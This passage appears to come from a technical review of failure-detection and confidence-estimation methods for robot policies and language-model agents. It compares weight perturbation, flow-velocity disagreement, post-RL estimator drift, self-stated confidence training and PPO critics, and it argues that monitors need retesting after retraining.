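SAFE and its successors need recorded failures. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead imitate an ensemble by making small random changes to one trained policy:

1. Choose some of the policy's weight matrices, and add a small random matrix to each to make a variant of the policy. Repeat this to get four variants, which stay the same for the whole rollout.
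2. At each decision, give the original and the variants the same observation and the same starting noise, and compute the variance of their planned actions.
3. Average this variance over the last five decisions, and raise an alarm above a conformal threshold.

The robot executes only the original policy's actions. For a weight matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs, the random change is

$$\Delta W = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\,AB^{\top}$$

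where *A* and *B* are narrow matrices of random numbers and σ sets the strength. Storing two narrow matrices takes far less memory than storing another full one. The idea is that if the training data determined the right action firmly, a slightly different network should choose nearly the same one.

The simulated tests used π0.5, an imitation-learned policy, in 6,000 rollouts with changed object positions, backgrounds or object appearances. Another test used a real arm that had been trained with a green cup and had to pick up a black one. Detection time is the percentage of the rollout completed by the first alarm, averaged over detected failures.

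| Method | AUROC, simulation | Balanced accuracy | Detection time | AUROC, real arm | Detection time, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation | 0.866 | 0.760 | 55.7 | 0.862 | 51.5 |
| Entropy of sampled positions | 0.843 | 0.706 | 56.8 | 0.716 | 33.4 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.814 | 0.712 | 49.3 | 0.803 | 48.0 |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 0.630 | 67.5 | 0.948 | 60.3 |
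| Distance to feature clusters | 0.625 | 0.568 | 71.9 | 0.822 | 50.7 |

Weight perturbation had a higher AUROC than the variance of sampled actions in all 12 simulated test suites. Its lead over the entropy method is less clear, because the entropy method did better in six of the 12. Each method's average detection time in simulation leaves out suites where that method detected too few failures or raised too many false alarms, so the averages cover different suites. On the real arm, random network distillation did best, possibly because novelty and failure are more closely correlated when there is only one task. That test had only 20 failures, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

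The simulated AUROCs are probably somewhat too high for every method, because Lee and Har used the highest score in each rollout and failed LIBERO rollouts last longer than successful ones. Even if the scores were independent random noise, a failed rollout twice as long as a successful one would contain the higher maximum two-thirds of the time, giving an AUROC of 0.67. Cutting the rollouts to equal length, as Gu and colleagues did, would remove this bias.

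The method needs no training, but σ has to be tuned. In simulation the best σ for π0.5 was 0.6. After Lee and Har fine-tuned the policy for the real arm, the best value was 0.1, and at 0.3 the AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.40. They used 20 successful and ten failed rollouts to find this. The number of variants mattered much less, since a single variant gave an average AUROC of 0.852 in simulation.

Policies such as π0 and π0.5 generate actions by *flow matching*. They start from random noise and move it towards an action in small steps, with the network supplying the direction and speed, or *velocity*, of each step. One network can produce very different actions from different noise simply because there are several good ways to pick up a cup. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, therefore compare the velocities that several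 networks compute from the same intermediate point. If networks 1 and 2 have velocities $u^1$ and $u^2$, the KL divergence between their action distributions is

$$D = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|u^1_s(x_s) - u^2_s(x_s)\big\|^2\,ds$$

where *s* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished action) and the average is over points $x_s$ generated by the first network. The weight *s*/(1 − *s*) is 1 halfway through and 9 at *s* = 0.9. Late differences count for more because little noise is left to hide them. If both networks know the same two ways to grasp the cup, their velocities agree and the disagreement is zero, however widely the sampled actions vary.

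The policies in this study learned by imitation, and the method still needs a small ensemble. Its overall accuracy in detecting failures was 8 percentage points higher than that of existing methods. Römer and colleagues also used the signal to decide which new demonstrations to collect. With the same number of demonstrations, average success on three real tasks was 47%, compared with 39% without this selection. Technische Universität München's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026) describes a robot from the same group that stops when it is unsure and waits for a person to help it practise the movement.

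### Confidence estimators before and after reinforcement learning

Engineers often train a language model further after building a monitor for it. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) measured how this affects estimators of whether the model's answer is correct. Ren, Zhang and colleagues fitted the estimators to a base model, then applied them unchanged to the same model after reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks with tools. The table shows the estimators' AUROCs on a set of factual questions.

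| Estimator | Main input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICE, random forest | Predictions of intermediate layers compared with the final one | 0.773 | 0.559 |
| HTC | Summary statistics of the reasoning and tool use | 0.765 | 0.675 |
| CCPS | Response of internal features to small perturbations | 0.745 | 0.491 |
| MICE, logistic regression | As for the random forest | 0.741 | 0.567 |
| DACA | Agreement with an earlier version of the model | 0.659 | 0.656 |
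| P(Sufficient) | Whether the collected information is enough to answer | 0.627 | 0.689 |

The two estimators that performed worst on the base model were among the best three afterwards, while CCPS fell from useful to no better than guessing. Anyone who chose an estimator by its base-model results would have picked one that later failed.

To find the cause, Ren and colleagues selected questions for which both models had the same tool results and gave the same answer. The loss of AUROC shrank but did not disappear. They then replaced the trained model's reasoning with the base model's. This recovered 52% of the remaining loss for MICE with a random forest and 45% for MICE with logistic regression, but only 11% for CCPS. Changed reasoning text therefore explains about half of the remaining loss for MICE but little of it for CCPS. Changes in the internal features may have affected CCPS more,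 and replacing the text doesn't undo those.

Their correction, StaR-TTA, relies on the fact that, even after the training, answers that the model repeats when asked again are more likely to be correct.

1. On the base model, keep the reasoning and tool results fixed and sample five short answers to each question. Measure how often they match the original answer, how concentrated they are, and how far the most common answer leads the next.
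2. Train a confidence scorer on these measures, internal features and trajectory statistics, using questions with known answers.
3. After reinforcement learning, sample answers from the new model and rank its trajectories by their stability and by agreement with the base model's answers. This step needs no correct answers.
4. Fit a small correction that moves the scores towards this ranking, with a penalty for moving them far.

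If four of the five answers, including the original, are "Paris" and one is "Lyon", the match rate is 0.8 and the lead is 0.6.

Over four question-answering benchmarks, the corrected estimator averaged an AUROC of 0.721, while the best alternative averaged about 0.65. However, a plain average of the three stability measures had an AUROC of around 0.7 to 0.8 on four datasets. Much of the improvement may therefore come from asking the question five times, and an engineer should try that before building the rest. Stability measures also cannot detect a wrong answer that the model repeats every time.

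### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Another approach is to make the confidence estimate part of the agent's training. Hathidara had a language model with 7 billion weights state, at every step, its confidence *c* that the whole task would succeed. If *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward for the stated confidence is

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

An agent with a 30% chance of success scores 0.79 on average if it states 30% and 0.43 if it states 90%, so it scores best by stating its true chance. The reinforcement-learning method already runs several attempts at each task, and the outcomes serve as labels for the forecasts.

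The first experiments trained the model on recorded attempts at household tasks (ALFWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The untrained agent made these attempts, so the tests measure how well the trained model predicts the untrained agent's success.

| AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
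| Step number and text length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Untrained confidence, after removing step number and length | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.509 |
| Trained confidence, after removing step number and length | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

Training clearly improved the forecasts, but on two of the three tasks a predictor that used only the step number and output length did better. Long attempts tend to fail, so elapsed time confounds these forecasts as it does robot failure detectors. Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that step number and output length could predict and computed the AUROC of the rest. Almost no signal remained for the untrained model, while the trained model kept a modest signal on ALFWorld and TextWorld and a strong one on WebShop.

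In a second set of experiments, the agent learned from its own live attempts in ALFWorld. The AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward, compared with 0.02 for an agent rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and task success did not fall. The agent mostly learned to recognise, from the first step, which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Each version of the reward had only one training run, so the differences between versions may be due to chance.

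Training also made the entropy of the word probabilities a misleading predictor of success. In the untrained model, entropy predicted success better than the stated confidence did. Training cut it to about a sixth, and low entropy then had an AUROC for success of 0.399 on TextWorld and 0.430 on WebShop. Since both values are below 0.5, entropy tended to be lower at steps of failing attempts than at steps of successful ones.

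### A PPO critic as a confidence score

A critic gives a poor account of its own policy in many tasks, but Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, found a setting that suits it. Their language models estimate a number from a description, such as the carbohydrate in a meal or the price of an appliance. They trained the models with PPO, whose critic learns to predict the reward. If the final answer is wrong by ξ, one version of the reward is

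$$R = 8\,e^{-\xi^2/(2\cdot 10^2)}$$

An exact answer earns a reward of 8, and the confidence score is the critic's prediction divided by 8. An answer certain to be wrong by 7.5 grams should score about 0.75, and one certain to be wrong by 30 grams about 0.01. The score is not a probability, because 0.5 could mean either that the answer is certain to be wrong by about 12 grams or that it is equally likely to be exact or wildly wrong.

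On both tasks, and with models of 4 and 8 billion weights, the critic ranked the errors better than the models' word probabilities or stated confidence did. It still did so when the language or the type of product changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples produced more accurate numbers, but the fine-tuned models' confidence scores were poorly related to the errors.

Several things make this easier than judging a robot in the middle of a task. The reward measures exactly the error the user cares about, and it arrives once, at the end. The settings also meant that the critic was trained on Monte Carlo targets, which its own errors cannot distort. Dhaliwal and colleagues also used validation data to select the version of the critic that ranked errors best, a check that a critic left over from ordinary training has not had.

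### Testing the monitor again after retraining

An engineer who retrains a policy should treat its monitor as untested. Ren and colleagues' estimators failed even though the questions were of the same kind, and entropy changed direction in Hathidara's agents. After fine-tuning, Lee and Har had to reduce their perturbations to a sixth of their previous strength. In each case the policy kept running normally, and only a comparison with new outcomes could show that the signal had changed.

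A small test is enough to detect a large fall in AUROC. With 20 successful and 20 failed rollouts, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.09, so a fall from 0.745 to 0.491 would be 2.7 standard errors. Detecting a fall of 0.05 would take roughly 270 rollouts of each kind. The engineer also needs new successful rollouts to reset the alarm threshold, since the old ones came from a different policy.

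The test should cover calibration as well as ranking. After reinforcement learning, P(Sufficient) ranked answers better, as measured by AUROC, but on the four benchmarks its stated probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 33 to 64 percentage points on average. An alarm that weighed those probabilities against the drawbacks of a handover would therefore make bad decisions.
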